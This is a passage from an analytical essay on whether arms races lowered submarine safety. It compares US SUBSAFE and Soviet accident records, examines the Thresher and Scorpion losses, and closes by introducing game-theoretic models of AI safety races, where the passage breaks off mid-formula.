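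Naval Reactors also came under suspicion. Rear Admiral John Maurer, who spoke for the submarine fleet, told Congress that its rigid procedure for restarting a reactor might have deprived Thresher of the time it needed. Rickover answered that no crew would keep following a checklist if doing so would kill them, and that he had been cutting the restart time since Nautilus. According to Callaghan, the Court meant to raise its concerns about reactor operation, but Rickover seems to have persuaded it to leave them out. If so, the Navy's strongest advocate for safety used his influence to keep his own office out of the findings. Callaghan's source is an interview with the former secretary of the Navy and a retired admiral, 24 years later, so the account is far from certain.

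Rickover could also be useful outside his own field. In 1973, ten years after SUBSAFE began, he discovered that a faulty depth gauge had led the crew of USS Greenling to run far deeper than they believed. A second gauge was reading correctly, but it was badly placed and the crew had ignored it. Although depth gauges were not his responsibility, Rickover got the problem fixed.

### Congress and the Thresher inquiry

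Much of Rickover's power came from the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, a committee of both houses of Congress that oversaw the nuclear program. When Thresher sank, two of the committee's staff, Conway and Bauser, worried that the Navy might whitewash the loss, so they arranged for two committee staff to attend every session of the Court of Inquiry. When the Court's president, Admiral Austin, called a closed session, the other visitors left but the two men stayed. After a moment's hesitation, the Court continued.

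The committee then held its own hearings, on 26 and 27 June and 23 July 1963, and again on 1 July 1964. The secretary of the Navy, Fred Korth, refused to declassify any of the transcripts. The committee's staff kept pressing and warned that other committees might investigate too. Korth's successor was more willing, and the government published the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Loss of the U.S.S. "Thresher"* (1965), a volume of nearly 200 pages. Callaghan judges that most of the redactions concern depth, speed and details of the reactor, and that they do little harm to the record.

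The hearings exposed problems the Navy would have preferred to keep private, including regular departures from construction specifications at Portsmouth that the yard's superintendent did not know about. At the last hearing, Rear Admiral C. A. Curtze, deputy chief of the Bureau of Ships, repeated his chief's admission that "we moved too fast and too far in areas of offensive and defensive capabilities," and added that safety had not kept pace. His testimony strongly supports the race-to-the-bottom argument, but he gave it to a committee that had called the Navy back after a year to explain what it had done about the problem.

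The Navy set up SUBSAFE three weeks before the first hearing, so the hearings did not create the program, but they made it harder to let it lapse. Duncan writes that the Navy at first meant to end SUBSAFE once existing submarines met the new specifications, but kept it going because the Navy learned from experience that aging boats needed continual checks.

American openness had limits. The Court of Inquiry heard most of its evidence behind closed doors, as Invention & Technology's *What Sank The Thresher?* reports, and part of the committee's investigation was secret too. The committee also had little interest in tracing the disaster to Rickover, its ally in the Navy, and Callaghan complains that its members often got lost in technical detail. But they did not depend on Portsmouth or the Bureau for their careers, and they could compel an admiral to answer their questions.

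### Komsomolets and the ships the navy had to accept

In November 1964 the Soviet military newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda* printed a naval officer's explanation of Thresher's loss, which Callaghan quotes. The officer wrote that American "businessmen in uniform" had conducted the trials "with criminal haste." Soviet newspapers had not reported K-19's reactor accident three years earlier.

When K-278, the *Komsomolets*, sank in April 1989, the authorities announced the loss of a Soviet submarine immediately for the first time, and a public quarrel followed. The newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* published articles that blamed an inadequately trained crew. The articles relied on witnesses who included the boat's deputy chief designer and the official responsible for handing it over to the navy. Five surviving officers replied in *Krasnaya Zvezda* in March 1990 that they now had to defend their dead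 shipmates against journalists.

Bystrov, the military newspaper's naval editor, took the survivors' side and listed the boat's defects. The bulkheads could not seal the last three compartments from one another while the submarine was moving. Some electrical circuits had no protection against short circuits, so fires broke out in other compartments. The emergency breathing system killed men who used it as intended. Bystrov was arguing the navy's side, and the designers had their own reputations to protect, so neither side's account settles how much the crew's training mattered.

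His account of how ships entered service matters more here, because it does not depend on who was right about the fire. Admiral Sergeyev, chief of the navy's main staff from 1964 to 1977, told him that he had once ordered his officers not to sign for several ships at the end of the year. The guns on one of them did not fire. Dmitry Ustinov, a secretary of the Communist Party's Central Committee, summoned Sergeyev and asked what would happen to the shipyard workers' bonuses. Sergeyev offered to approve bonuses for the hull and the engines, but not the ship. The certificate was eventually signed and backdated, and sailors called such ships "doves of peace."

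Sergeyev had high rank, saw the defect and refused to sign, but he could not hold the ship back because a Party official who cared about production could overrule him. The navy had few other ways to press its suppliers. It could not choose its yards, and a ship meant to last 25 years might be guaranteed for only two and a half. From 1985 to 1989 the navy made 529 complaints about substandard equipment and won a little over three million roubles in fines, too little to put much pressure on a whole industry.

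Secrecy made this worse. In 22 years as a military journalist, Bystrov found that he could sometimes report accidents caused by sailors but never those caused by industry, because Soviet equipment was officially the most reliable in the world. The public therefore could not learn about faults such as badly assembled circuit breakers, which had caused the short circuits behind 16 recent submarine fires, according to one analysis.

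Bystrov gives two kinds of reason why the authorities accepted unfinished ships. One was the annual plan, with its deadlines and bonuses, which would have existed even without an American navy. The other was political prestige and the pursuit of strategic parity, that is, the arms race. He does not say how much each contributed, and only the plan comes up in Sergeyev's story.

Bystrov defended Soviet sailors by citing American accidents. He put the number on US submarines from 1985 to 1989 at 37, but gave no Soviet total for comparison. He also reported that the US Navy had ordered a 48-hour halt to operations in the autumn of 1989 after a run of accidents on submarines and surface ships.

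### When the rivalry changed

If institutions matter more than rivalry, a navy whose institutions stay the same should keep having the same kinds of accidents after a rival appears or disappears.

Before 1963, the US Navy had no organization devoted solely to submarine safety, and it lost submarines both before and during its rivalry with the Soviet Union. F-4 sank off Honolulu in 1915. Ships struck and sank S-51 in 1925 and S-4 in 1927. Squalus flooded through an open air valve on a test dive in 1939, and O-9, an old boat returned to service as war approached, was crushed on a deep dive in 1941. Between 1945 and the loss of Thresher, the Navy lost two more at sea, Cochino in 1949 and Stickleback in 1958. American submarines therefore sank even without the Soviet rivalry. But the early boats had far cruder equipment and spent much of their time on the surface among other ships, so the comparison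 is weak evidence of how much risk the rivalry added later.

Russia after 1991 is a closer test, because the race had ended and the navy had inherited its officers, yards and habits from the Soviet Union. On 12 August 2000 the cruise-missile submarine Kursk sank during an exercise in the Barents Sea, killing all 118 people aboard. Russian investigators concluded that hydrogen peroxide leaked from a practice torpedo and exploded, and that the resulting fire set off other warheads. The British navy had given up peroxide torpedoes after one exploded aboard HMS Sidon in 1955. Friedman asks whether the Kursk accident is evidence that the large Soviet torpedoes were a bad idea in the first place. The Russian navy took two days to announce the sinking, and senior officers blamed a collision with a foreign submarine.

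Old hazards and secrecy persisted after the arms race ended. In 2003 the retired submarine K-159 sank while under tow to a scrapyard, and nine of the ten men aboard died. In 2008 the fire-extinguishing system on Nerpa, a new submarine on trials, went off by mistake, and the gas killed 20 people. Fire-extinguishing gas had also killed men on an Echo I boat in 1980. In 2019 a fire killed 14 men on a deep-diving nuclear craft, and the Kremlin treated the details as a state secret.

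Someone who blames the arms race can reply that Russia ran out of money at the same time as the race ended. In the 1990s the navy could not pay for proper repairs and often could not pay its sailors, and its crews spent little time at sea. Nerpa lay unfinished for years for lack of funds, and K-159 was a rusting hulk. A well-run navy might also have had accidents under those conditions. The shortage had begun before 1991, since Bystrov was already writing that submariners trained only occasionally because the navy was saving money on everything except weapons.

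Poverty explains some of these accidents better than others. Kursk had been in service for less than six years, so its hull was not worn out, although money would have helped with training and the upkeep of its torpedoes. A poor navy can also keep its submarines in port. If a rule forbids uncertified boats to dive, a shortage of money should reduce the number of submarines at sea before it reduces their safety. No one knows whether the US Navy would have kept to such a rule through a collapse like Russia's, because it has never faced one. After 1991 its submarine force had fewer boats, fewer people and less money, though the cuts were much smaller than Russia's, and it has not lost a submarine at sea since.

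## Did SUBSAFE produce the better American record?

In 2003 Sullivan gave Congress the figures that SUBSAFE's reputation rests on. Between 1915 and 1963 the US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. In the forty years after it created the program it lost one, USS Scorpion, which was not SUBSAFE certified. At the old rate the Navy would have lost about 13.

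Luck is unlikely to explain a gap that large. If the yearly risk had never changed, each of the 17 losses would have been equally likely to fall in any year from 1915 to 2003, and the chance of at most one falling in the last forty years would be about 1 in 2,000. This shows that submarines became safer, but not that SUBSAFE was the reason, because nearly everything about them changed over that period.

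### Which losses to count

Cox's list of American submarine accidents shows roughly what the older figure includes. From 1915 to 1941, nine boats in commission sank. Four had been in collisions, one ran aground, and four flooded or gave way under pressure. At least six more were lost by accident during World War II, four of them in groundings. Cochino, Stickleback and Thresher were lost between 1946 and 1963. That makes 18, so Sullivan must have counted by slightly different rules. At least 11 of the 18 sank for reasons that SUBSAFE does not address.

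Sullivan also treats the two periods differently. He discounts Scorpion partly because the evidence suggests SUBSAFE would not have saved it. By the same reasoning, he should remove the rammed and grounded boats from the sixteen.

A count that starts in 1946 compares submarines that are at least somewhat alike. Cochino burned after an electrical fire set off explosions in its battery. Stickleback lost power, broke the surface just ahead of an American escort ship and sank after the collision. That leaves Thresher as the only postwar loss that the Navy blamed on flooding from within. The table repeats the calculation for each way of counting:

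| Losses counted | Before SUBSAFE | Expected in the next 40 years | Actual | Chance of so few if the risk had not changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All non-combat, from 1915 | 16 in 48 years | 13 | 1 | 1 in 2,000 |
| All non-combat, from 1946 | 3 in 17 years | 7 | 1 | 1 in 12 |
| The same without Thresher | 2 in 17 years | 5 | 1 | 1 in 5 |
| Internal flooding only, from 1946 | 1 in 17 years | 2 | 0 | 3 in 10 |

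Leaving out Thresher, as the third row does, makes sense because its sinking is the reason the record is divided at 1963. A period that ends with a disaster tends to look worse than average, and the years after it look like an improvement even if nothing has changed.

On the narrowest count, a record as good as the Navy's would occur by chance three times in ten. If an electrical failure sank Thresher, the Navy had no postwar flooding losses before or after SUBSAFE, so comparing the two periods provides no evidence of the program's effect.

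These figures are unfair to SUBSAFE in one respect, because nuclear submarines dive deeper and spend far more time submerged than the diesel boats they replaced. Even keeping yearly losses constant would therefore have been an achievement. In June 2018, Cox wrote that the Navy had still lost no submarine with all of the program's upgrades and certifications.

The definition of a loss matters after 1963 too. In 1969 the diesel submarine Chopper lost electrical power during an exercise off Cuba and plunged until its bow reached 1,011 feet, far below its test depth of 400 feet. The crew brought it home, but the dive had strained the hull so badly that the Navy retired it within days. A fire on Bonefish in 1988 killed three men and ended its career. In 2012 a shipyard worker set fire to USS Miami, and the Navy dropped its plans to repair it when the estimate passed $700 million. The count excludes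 all three because they didn't sink. Fire has destroyed two American submarines since the 1960s, a period in which the Navy has lost none to flooding at sea.

### Submarines became safer everywhere

SUBSAFE does not explain improvements that other navies shared. *A 60-year statistical assessment*, which covers submarine accidents from 1946 to 2005, puts annual losses at 0.92 per 500 available submarines up to 1974 and 0.31 after that. Deaths also fell by about two thirds. The figures appear to cover all navies. The earlier period includes 1968, when Israel, France, the Soviet Union and the United States each lost a submarine within four months.

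RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, attributes much of the improvement in crews' survival to stricter selection, better training and operating doctrine (RSIS 2009). Any navy could adopt these measures without a certification program.

At the later rate, a fleet of 100 submarines would lose about two in 31 years. The American fleet was roughly that size for much of the period and lost none. A fleet with the same loss rate would lose none about one time in seven by chance. The US Navy therefore probably did better than average, but its record of sinkings is too short to prove it.

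### The two navies per year of operation

Totals exaggerate the difference between the two superpowers because the Soviet Union had more nuclear submarines. *Accidents in Nuclear Ships* (Ølgaard 1996), a survey for NKS, adjusts for this by estimating how many years each navy's reactors had operated up to 1994. Its estimates are 3,600 reactor-years for the United States, 7,700 for the Soviet Union and Russia, and 500 for Britain and France together. Most Soviet submarines had two reactors and American ones had one, so these figures correspond to very roughly 3,600 American and 4,000 Soviet and Russian submarine-years.

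Over the whole Cold War, the US Navy lost one nuclear submarine for every 1,800 years of operation. The Soviet Navy lost one for every 1,300 years, or one for every 1,000 if the count includes K-429, which it raised. By either count, the Soviet loss rate was less than twice the American rate.

The gap is wider from mid-1963 on, when the United States lost one submarine and the Soviet Union lost four. But if both navies had run the same risk per submarine, a split this favorable to the United States would still occur by chance nearly one time in four.

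Ølgaard gets a clearer result by counting all severe accidents, meaning those that sank a vessel, forced the navy to retire it or replace its reactors, or killed more than five people. The Soviet side had 20 and the West had three. He puts the overall Soviet accident rate per reactor-year at three to four times the Western rate. The ratio per submarine would be about twice that.

The difference is greatest for reactors. Ølgaard counts 16 Soviet reactor accidents and no Western ones. At the Soviet rate per reactor-year, the Western navies would have had between eight and nine accidents on average, and the chance of having none would have been about 1 in 5,000. This is the strongest statistical evidence that the American record was better, but it concerns reactors, which Naval Reactors controlled and SUBSAFE did not cover.

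Secrecy could account for part of the contrast. Ølgaard warns that the US Navy may have been better at keeping its accidents out of the news. A ruined reactor would be hard to hide for decades, though, because someone has to remove and dispose of it. Ølgaard matched most of the damaged Soviet reactors to known accidents.

His survey contains modest evidence for SUBSAFE itself. Three of the five American events he accepts as credible were seawater leaks, the last in December 1967. If the public record is reasonably complete, seawater leaks were the typical serious accident on early American nuclear submarines and then became rare while the Navy was applying the new rules across its fleet.

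### Britain, France and the trouble with small accidents

Britain and France lost no nuclear submarines in those 500 reactor-years, but at the Soviet rate of sinkings they would have expected only half a loss between them. Fleets that small could have been as dangerous as the Soviet one and still lost no submarines.

Britain and France did have serious accidents. In March 1994 the seawater cooling of a steam condenser failed on the French attack submarine Émeraude. Pressure built up until the condenser exploded, and the steam killed ten men, including the captain. The crew brought the boat back to Toulon on its diesel engine and batteries. This one accident gives Britain and France a severe-accident rate per reactor-year close to the Soviet rate, although a single event is weak evidence of the underlying risk.

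In February 2009 the British missile submarine HMS Vanguard and the French Le Triomphant collided in the Atlantic. Arms Control Wonk's *When SSBNs Collide* (2009) reports that both suffered heavy damage but nobody was hurt.

With so few sinkings, it is tempting to count smaller accidents instead. Benda, Chandra and colleagues (2019), in *Silent Dangers*, did this for six navies. They collected 483 cases since 1958 and divided the number for each class of submarine by the number of boats and by the years between the first launch and the last retirement. These are some of the results, where a higher number means more reported accidents per submarine and year:

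| Navy | Early class | Middle class | Later class |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Skate, 0.072 | Sturgeon, 0.018 | Los Angeles, 0.016 |
| Soviet Union | November, 0.071 | Victor I, 0.021 | Victor III, 0.006 |
| Britain | Valiant, 0.179 | Swiftsure, 0.020 | Trafalgar, 0.023 |
| France | | | Rubis, 0.013 |

The safety scores from Benda and colleagues should not be taken at face value. By these scores, the British had the most dangerous early submarines, and the Soviet Victor III was more than twice as safe as the Los Angeles class. The American Virginia class, which the Navy designed and built entirely under SUBSAFE, scores 0.126, worse than the November class. Benda and colleagues relied mostly on English-language sources and say that uneven reporting may explain some of their findings.

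Open governments look worse in such a catalog because they answer questions about collisions in public, which Soviet captains did not have to do. After HMS Astute ran onto a sandbank in 2010, members of Parliament asked how often British submarines hit things, and the government reported 17 collisions since 1988, according to StrategyPage's *Submarines* (2010).

Differing definitions make accident counts as hard to compare as secrecy does. A Russian text from the 1990s in the CIA's files claims that American nuclear submarines had 34 emergencies in 1989 alone, including 12 fires, and that the Russian side had never had such a year. Bystrov had counted only 37 in the five years ending in 1989. The Day's *Major submarine accidents remain isolated but costly* cites Navy safety center figures showing 906 accidents in the American submarine force since fiscal 2005, of which only 18 killed or permanently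 disabled somebody or did at least $2 million in damage.

The downward trend in the table is more believable than the comparison between navies, since each navy's openness about accidents probably changed less than its submarines did. American, Soviet and British boats all improved greatly after the first generation. Reistad and Ølgaard find the same trend in the Soviet fleet, where accidents per submarine built fell from 0.33 in the first generation to 0.10 in the second and 0.07 in the third. They credit safer designs, though the later boats had also had less time to have accidents. Even so, the Soviet navy clearly became safer without SUBSAFE, and the US Navy probably would have too.

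### Most Soviet deaths had other causes

Suppose the Soviet navy had copied SUBSAFE in 1963 and followed it perfectly. Reistad and Ølgaard's breakdown of 110 incidents on Soviet and Russian nuclear ships gives an idea of how many lives that could have saved:

| Type of incident | Number | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Fires and explosions | 34 | 326 |
| Reactor failures and runaway chain reactions | 44 | 35 |
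| Collisions | 10 | 27 |
| Flooding | 8 | 16 |
| Other | 14 | 11 |

Flooding caused about 4 percent of the deaths. Even excluding the 118 men who died on Kursk, fires and explosions killed 13 times as many people as flooding did.

SUBSAFE also covers the systems that bring a damaged submarine to the surface. The Soviet submarines K-8, K-219 and K-278 all reached the surface, so a lack of such systems did not sink them. They sank later because their crews could not put out the fires or keep the boats afloat. Ølgaard concludes that the submarines had poor fire protection, the crews had poor training, or both.

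K-429, which flooded through an open duct, is the exception. SUBSAFE's rules on overdue work might have kept it in port. The totals also leave out diesel submarines, on which flooding did more harm. One of these, S-80, sank in January 1961 with all 68 of its crew after its snorkel or a hatch failed, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

The American creation of SUBSAFE has little to do with the continuing Soviet disasters, though the two are often contrasted. SUBSAFE's rules were about keeping water out. The US Navy left fire, weapons and reactors to other programs, and these better explain the difference between the two navies. The contrast still counts against the idea that arms races must lower standards, because those programs belonged to the same navy in the same race.

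### San Francisco hits a mountain

Individual cases can show how a safety system works even when there are too few for statistics. People in the SUBSAFE program point to USS San Francisco, which survived a collision with an underwater mountain in 2005.

In 2005 the emergency blow brought the submarine to the surface, which Thresher's had failed to do in 1963 and which was one of the purposes of the redesign. It is less certain that certification saved the hull, because strong hulls have also saved submarines in navies that never had SUBSAFE. Ølgaard wrote in 1996 that collisions and groundings had been frequent among nuclear ships but, as far as he knew, had never led to a serious accident, because warships are built to survive nearby explosions. He overlooked the 28 deaths on K-56, but that submarine stayed afloat long enough for its captain to ground it on a sandbank.

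### Twenty years on, the standards had slipped

In 1984, NAVSEA ordered a full evaluation of SUBSAFE to find out whether people were still working with the required discipline. By then, the Navy had gone 16 years without losing a submarine at sea.

The safety office set up in September 1985 found discrepancies inside the SUBSAFE boundary, and several components that the program covered failed in service. The Navy's chief engineer then appointed a group of senior specialists to review the program at submarine facilities. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 made their work more urgent. According to Sullivan, the reviews found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success". People had begun to treat the standards as goals instead of requirements, and had become careless about aspects of the submarines' configuration.

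These findings weaken the argument from the loss record. The Navy lost no submarines whether people followed the rules strictly or loosely, so a run of safe years cannot show that a safety program is working, at least when accidents are this rare.

They also bear on the argument that arms races lower safety standards. Sullivan blames the problems on success and does not mention deadlines or the Soviet fleet. That argument would lead us to expect yards cutting corners to save time, because competition was intense in the mid-1980s and the Soviet navy was catching up in quietness. Sullivan's summary is brief, and he was an official defending the program, so schedule pressure may have played a part that he left out. Still, his account suggests that a navy can lose its discipline because it feels safe as well as because it feels threatened.

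The Navy did find the problem before it killed anyone. In 1985 it had auditors whose job was to look for such problems, whereas in 1962 nobody above the shipyard knew how many of Thresher's joints were failing inspection.

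## What safety cost the US Navy, and whether its lead made it affordable

The accident record leaves it uncertain how many submarines SUBSAFE saved. It is easier to see what the Navy gave up for the program, which matters as much to the argument about arms races. If the Navy had given up nothing to keep to higher standards, its doing so would be little evidence of how a competitor behaves under pressure.

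*Submiss* (Bradley 1999) gives the best figures for the 1960s, mostly from confidential Navy memoranda. Mark Bradley was a Senate aide who blamed the Navy for the 1968 loss of USS Scorpion, so the documents he quotes are more trustworthy than his conclusions from them.

### Depth, time and money

The depth limits imposed after Thresher's loss applied to every submarine the Navy had built since World War II. Scorpion, a sister of USS Skipjack, could go to 500 feet instead of 700. A shallower limit makes a submarine safer without new equipment. At 500 feet, the same amount of high-pressure air clears nearly 40 percent more water from the ballast tanks than at 700, and water comes through a broken pipe about 15 percent more slowly. But the submarine loses more than a quarter of the depth it can hide in. In April 1968, the Navy did not expect to certify Scorpion fully until 1974, eleven years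 after Thresher's loss.

The Thresher-class boats that were unfinished at the time of the accident arrived late. These eleven boats took two and a half years on average from launch to commissioning, compared with about a year for each of the three that entered service before the accident, including Thresher. Builders lengthened three of the later boats, Flasher, Greenling and Gato, by almost 14 feet, partly to add reserve buoyancy and make room for safety features. Greenling went to another yard for this work within a month of its launch in April 1964 and did not enter service until November 1967.

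If the later boats had kept to the earlier pace, the Navy would have gained about 14 years of submarine service. This excludes Jack, which also had an experimental propulsion system. The estimate is rough because it ignores delays before launch and counts delays that had nothing to do with safety. The longer boats also gained intelligence equipment and better living quarters, and Tinosa was already about four months behind the earlier pace when Thresher sank. Missile submarines had the Navy's highest building priority, and the U.S. Naval Institute reports that they usually got the workers and materials when attack boats competed for them.

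Submarines already in service lost time in overhaul because workers had to examine the seawater and hydraulic pipes on more than 80 boats, replace faulty parts and reweld doubtful joints. A Navy study from the period found that the average submarine spent about 40 percent of its time in overhaul; at that rate, a navy needs five submarines to keep three out of the yard. Bradley gives no figure for the years before SUBSAFE, so it is unclear how much of the 40 percent the program caused.

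By 1967 the Navy had spent more than $500 million on SUBSAFE, and it expected to need at least $200 million more to certify all its submarines. Spread over four years, $500 million is about 3 percent of the $4.5 billion annual shipbuilding program that the Thresher inquiry recorded. Overhauls also became more expensive. Scorpion's full overhaul of 1963–64 cost $3.7 million, including $1.3 million for safety work, according to the notes to the U.S. Naval Institute's version of Bradley's article. A few years later a standard overhaul cost more than $20 million. The two overhaul totals may not cover the same things, and nobody has shown how much of the increase was due to SUBSAFE.

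Of all the effects of the Navy's safety measures, lost operations matter most to the argument and are the hardest to measure. There seems to be no public count of how many patrols the Navy cancelled, or how many Soviet submarines it failed to follow, because its own boats were in the yard or had to stay shallow.

### Scorpion's short overhaul

Scorpion entered the naval shipyard at Charleston in June 1963, a week after the Navy created SUBSAFE, and its overhaul was nearly finished when the new safety orders arrived. Workers inspected the hull and replaced many welds, but they had no authority to install the new emergency shutoff valves for seawater. They built an interim emergency blow system, but the Navy's ship systems command judged it unsuitable and ordered them to disconnect it. The Navy postponed both the valves and the blow system until the next overhaul, due in 1967.

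By then, senior officers were worried about how long submarines spent in the yard. In March 1966 the commander of Scorpion's squadron wrote to Vice Admiral Arnold Schade, head of the Atlantic submarine force, that the problem had become "a source of acute political embarrassment". He blamed a shortage of skilled workers, late orders for materials and the amount of work SUBSAFE required, and warned that Scorpion's next overhaul would be the longest yet. That summer, at Schade's request, the Chief of Naval Operations, Admiral David McDonald, approved a trial of shorter, cheaper and more frequent overhauls, starting with Scorpion and Tinosa.

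Scorpion was in the Norfolk yard from February to October 1967. The Navy paid $3.2 million for the work, including $2.3 million for refueling and altering the reactor, and sent the boat out without the shutoff valves or a working emergency blow system. Bradley calls it the cheapest submarine overhaul in US Navy history. The low price makes the missed work look greater than it was, because a repair ship and the boat's own crew did jobs that yard workers normally did. According to a Navy memorandum cited in the U.S. Naval Institute version, the labor came to 23,000 man-days, compared with 40,000 for Skipjack, which received the full SUBSAFE package.

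The Navy also cancelled a planned round of ultrasonic tests on Scorpion's hull, although an inspection in 1965 had found 317 defects inside the welds. The cancellation came less than five years after Portsmouth stopped its ultrasonic tests of Thresher's pipe joints. Engineers who later studied Scorpion's wreck nevertheless thought the hull had been in very good condition.

Bradley quotes two documents on why the Navy deferred safety work. According to an unsigned status report on the safety program, the Navy did so to shorten overhauls and to free the yards to build new submarines. In September 1967 McDonald's successor, Admiral Thomas Moorer, wrote to a congressman that "urgent operational commitments" sometimes required postponing part of the package. A boat with postponed work received only the minimum safety work and a certificate for a depth shallower than its design allowed.

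By the Navy's own account, then, operational demand was a reason, and this is the best American evidence after 1963 that racing lowers safety. The link to the Soviet Union is less direct, since neither quoted passage mentions that country. Bradley blames the Soviet competition and the Vietnam War together, and a shipyard can have late orders and too few welders without any foreign rival. Still, the Navy used its attack submarines mainly to hunt Soviet ones, so most of the commitments Moorer had in mind probably concerned the Soviet fleet.

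Moorer's policy also differed from simply lowering the standard, because the Navy traded depth for time at sea. If the shallower limit fully made up for the missing equipment, the crew was as safe as on a certified boat, and the Navy had only chosen which military advantage to give up. Captain Jared Clarke, the squadron commander in 1968, came close to saying this when he testified after the loss that Scorpion's other blow systems were more than adequate for its permitted depth. But a depth limit cannot stop a flooding submarine from sinking past it, and the missing valves and emergency blow system were meant for that situation.

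A former executive officer of Scorpion disputed much of Bradley's account in a letter to the naval magazine Proceedings (*Re*, 1998). He wrote that the boat's officers had proposed the short overhaul because the boat was in such good condition. He added that the new SUBSAFE systems had not been fully designed when it left the yard, and that all its existing safety systems worked. Another submariner, writing for the Naval Submarine League, complained that Bradley had no knowledge or experience of submarines.

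The former executive officer had served aboard for 54 months, but he was also defending his ship. His account matches the documents on the main point. He says the proposal won support because many people in the submarine force thought overhauls took too long. His claim about unfinished designs is harder to accept, because Skipjack, a boat of the same class, had received the full package by May 1968. He is more convincing on Scorpion's condition. Bradley emphasizes the 109 outstanding work orders, but the officer says these were normal for a boat finishing a three-month deployment. However, he does not answer one of Bradley's strongest points, that leaking valves had restricted Scorpion to 300 feet by March 1968.

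In 1969 the Navy took more care over USS Queenfish than it had over Scorpion, whose tests it had canceled to gain time at sea. Queenfish's extra year at sea led instead to more inspection and to the periodic inspection cards. *SUBSAFE*, a briefing for NASA managers (Lloyd, 2006), reports that tests on Queenfish gave surprisingly poor results and showed that SUBSAFE's controls were too weak.

### What sank Scorpion

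Scorpion sank on 22 May 1968, about 400 miles southwest of the Azores, with 99 men aboard. It was returning from the Mediterranean and had just been sent to watch a group of Soviet ships. The court of inquiry, led by Vice Admiral Austin, who had also led the Thresher inquiry, could not establish the cause. It found no evidence of a Soviet attack, and the wreck lay hundreds of miles from the Soviet group.

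Three other explanations have had serious support within the Navy:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | Could the full SUBSAFE package have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of Scorpion's own torpedoes exploded | Sound recordings suggested an explosion, and that the boat had turned back east | Photographs show no torpedo damage or debris from the torpedo room | Probably not, since SUBSAFE does not cover weapons |
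| Water entered through the trash disposal unit | A periscope was up; the unit had caused flooding before; debris came from the part of the boat where it was | The court did not think the unit a likely source of serious flooding | Possibly |
| The main battery exploded | A force from inside had torn off the battery covers | The battery had tested well in January, and the court thought an explosion improbable | Only if flooding followed and the crew could still respond |

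John Craven, the scientist who led the court's technical advisers, thought a torpedo was the more likely cause. Turning a submarine around was a standard way to stop a torpedo that had started by accident, because the turn triggered a device that shut off the torpedo's motor. This would explain why Scorpion was heading away from home. But a torpedo exploding inside the boat should have set off others, and the Navy's Bureau of Weapons rejected the torpedo theory. The engineers who examined photographs and debris in 1969 and 1970 favored a battery explosion as the cause, and said conclusive proof was unlikely.

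Schade believed the trash disposal unit had flooded the boat at periscope depth, about 60 feet. The crew ejected trash through a tunnel 10½ inches wide, with an outer valve and an inner door. If both were open at that depth, roughly 60 tons of water a minute would come in, ignoring losses at the edges. That is about twice the flow that the Thresher court calculated for a four-inch hole at 700 feet. But blowing the ballast tanks would have been much more effective than on Thresher, because the pressure at 60 feet is less than three times that at the surface.

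Sullivan told Congress that the evidence pointed to a cause that SUBSAFE would not have mitigated. Lloyd states flatly that the program would not have prevented the loss of Scorpion. The Navy also maintains that the cause is unknown. These claims are consistent only if SUBSAFE covered none of the plausible causes, but it did cover one of them, flooding through the trash disposal unit. The court went further than this evidence allows when it ruled out any connection with the missing safety work and called Scorpion's ability to recover from flooding "excellent". Operational demand did delay safety work on Scorpion, but nobody knows whether anyone died because of the delay.

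### How far ahead the Navy was

The Navy may have been able to accept the costs and delays of SUBSAFE because it was ahead of the Soviet Union. In 1963 it had more nuclear submarines, and they were much quieter. Bradley cites American intelligence estimates that an Echo II, a Soviet nuclear submarine armed with cruise missiles, needed more than 25 minutes to surface and fire, long enough for an American submarine to attack it first. In 1968 the Soviet navy still relied heavily on old diesel boats to shadow other ships. The US Navy could therefore wait an extra year for Tinosa without much danger.

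That judgment relies on hindsight, but the Navy's decisions depended on what it believed at the time. The histories of SUBSAFE do not report what intelligence, if any, the Navy consulted in the summer of 1963. The nearest evidence is from 1965, when an assistant secretary of the navy expected the Soviets to catch up in quietness. The Navy therefore had a lead but did not expect to keep it. That lead could still have absorbed a delay of a year or two, but the Navy had no reason to be relaxed about a longer one.

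If the lead explained the Navy's caution, the Navy should have been strictest when it was furthest ahead and less strict as the Soviets caught up. The dates do not fit this well. The Navy deferred Scorpion's safety work in 1966 and 1967, when its submarines were far quieter than Soviet ones. The fast Soviet Victor class arrived in 1967, and a hearing before the U.S. Congress between 1969 and 1971 had sections headed "Loss of U.S. numerical lead in nuclear submarines" and "Soviet submarines have high-speed capability". In the same years the Navy added the periodic inspections, and in 1974 it turned the SUBSAFE requirements into a permanent manual.

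Scorpion's loss complicates the comparison because it gave the Navy another reason to be careful just as the faster Soviet boats appeared. The Soviet Union was also completing about as many nuclear submarines as the United States in the 1960s, so admirals who counted boats may have felt less secure in 1966 than the US lead in quietness justified. Even so, the lead seems to explain why the Navy could start SUBSAFE better than it explains why the Navy kept the program.

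The Navy had little speed to spare. The lengthened boats of the Thresher class had the same reactor as the shorter ones, so they were probably slightly slower. A quieter propeller, unrelated to SUBSAFE, slowed the class much more. By one recollection, Thresher could reach 33 knots, while its sisters with the new propeller reached 28 or 29. The Navy accepted that loss to keep the boats quiet, which suggests that it was willing to give up speed for something it valued more.

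### What race models say about position

Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of races for dangerous technologies, mainly with AI in mind. Several of these models address whether a leader or a laggard is more likely to cut corners on safety.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models two states racing to use a new technology. At each step, a state can wait and learn more, use a powerful version, or use a safer but weaker one. A disaster harms both states.

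In this model, a state far behind usually holds back, because even a gamble would probably not let it win. A state that would not much mind losing usually holds back too, and greater hostility never makes the race safer. The dangerous competitor is a capable laggard facing a bitter enemy, since it can win, but only by taking risks. Once it catches up, it no longer needs to gamble, and the danger falls. But if hostility is only moderate, or the laggard is weak, catching up makes the race more dangerous.

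The early Soviet navy, with its rushed first boats and liquid-metal reactors, resembles the model's capable laggard. Its accidents per submarine fell in later generations as it caught up, as the model predicts, although other navies also became safer in those years. The three losses of the 1980s do not fit the model, because the Soviet navy had mostly caught up by then.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, examine how big a lead has to be. Their competitors buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. With two competitors, the chance that the first wins is

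*p*₁ / (*p*₁ + *p*₂),

where *p* is performance. The safety *s* that a competitor achieves is

*s* = *A* × *X*^α × *p*^(−θ),

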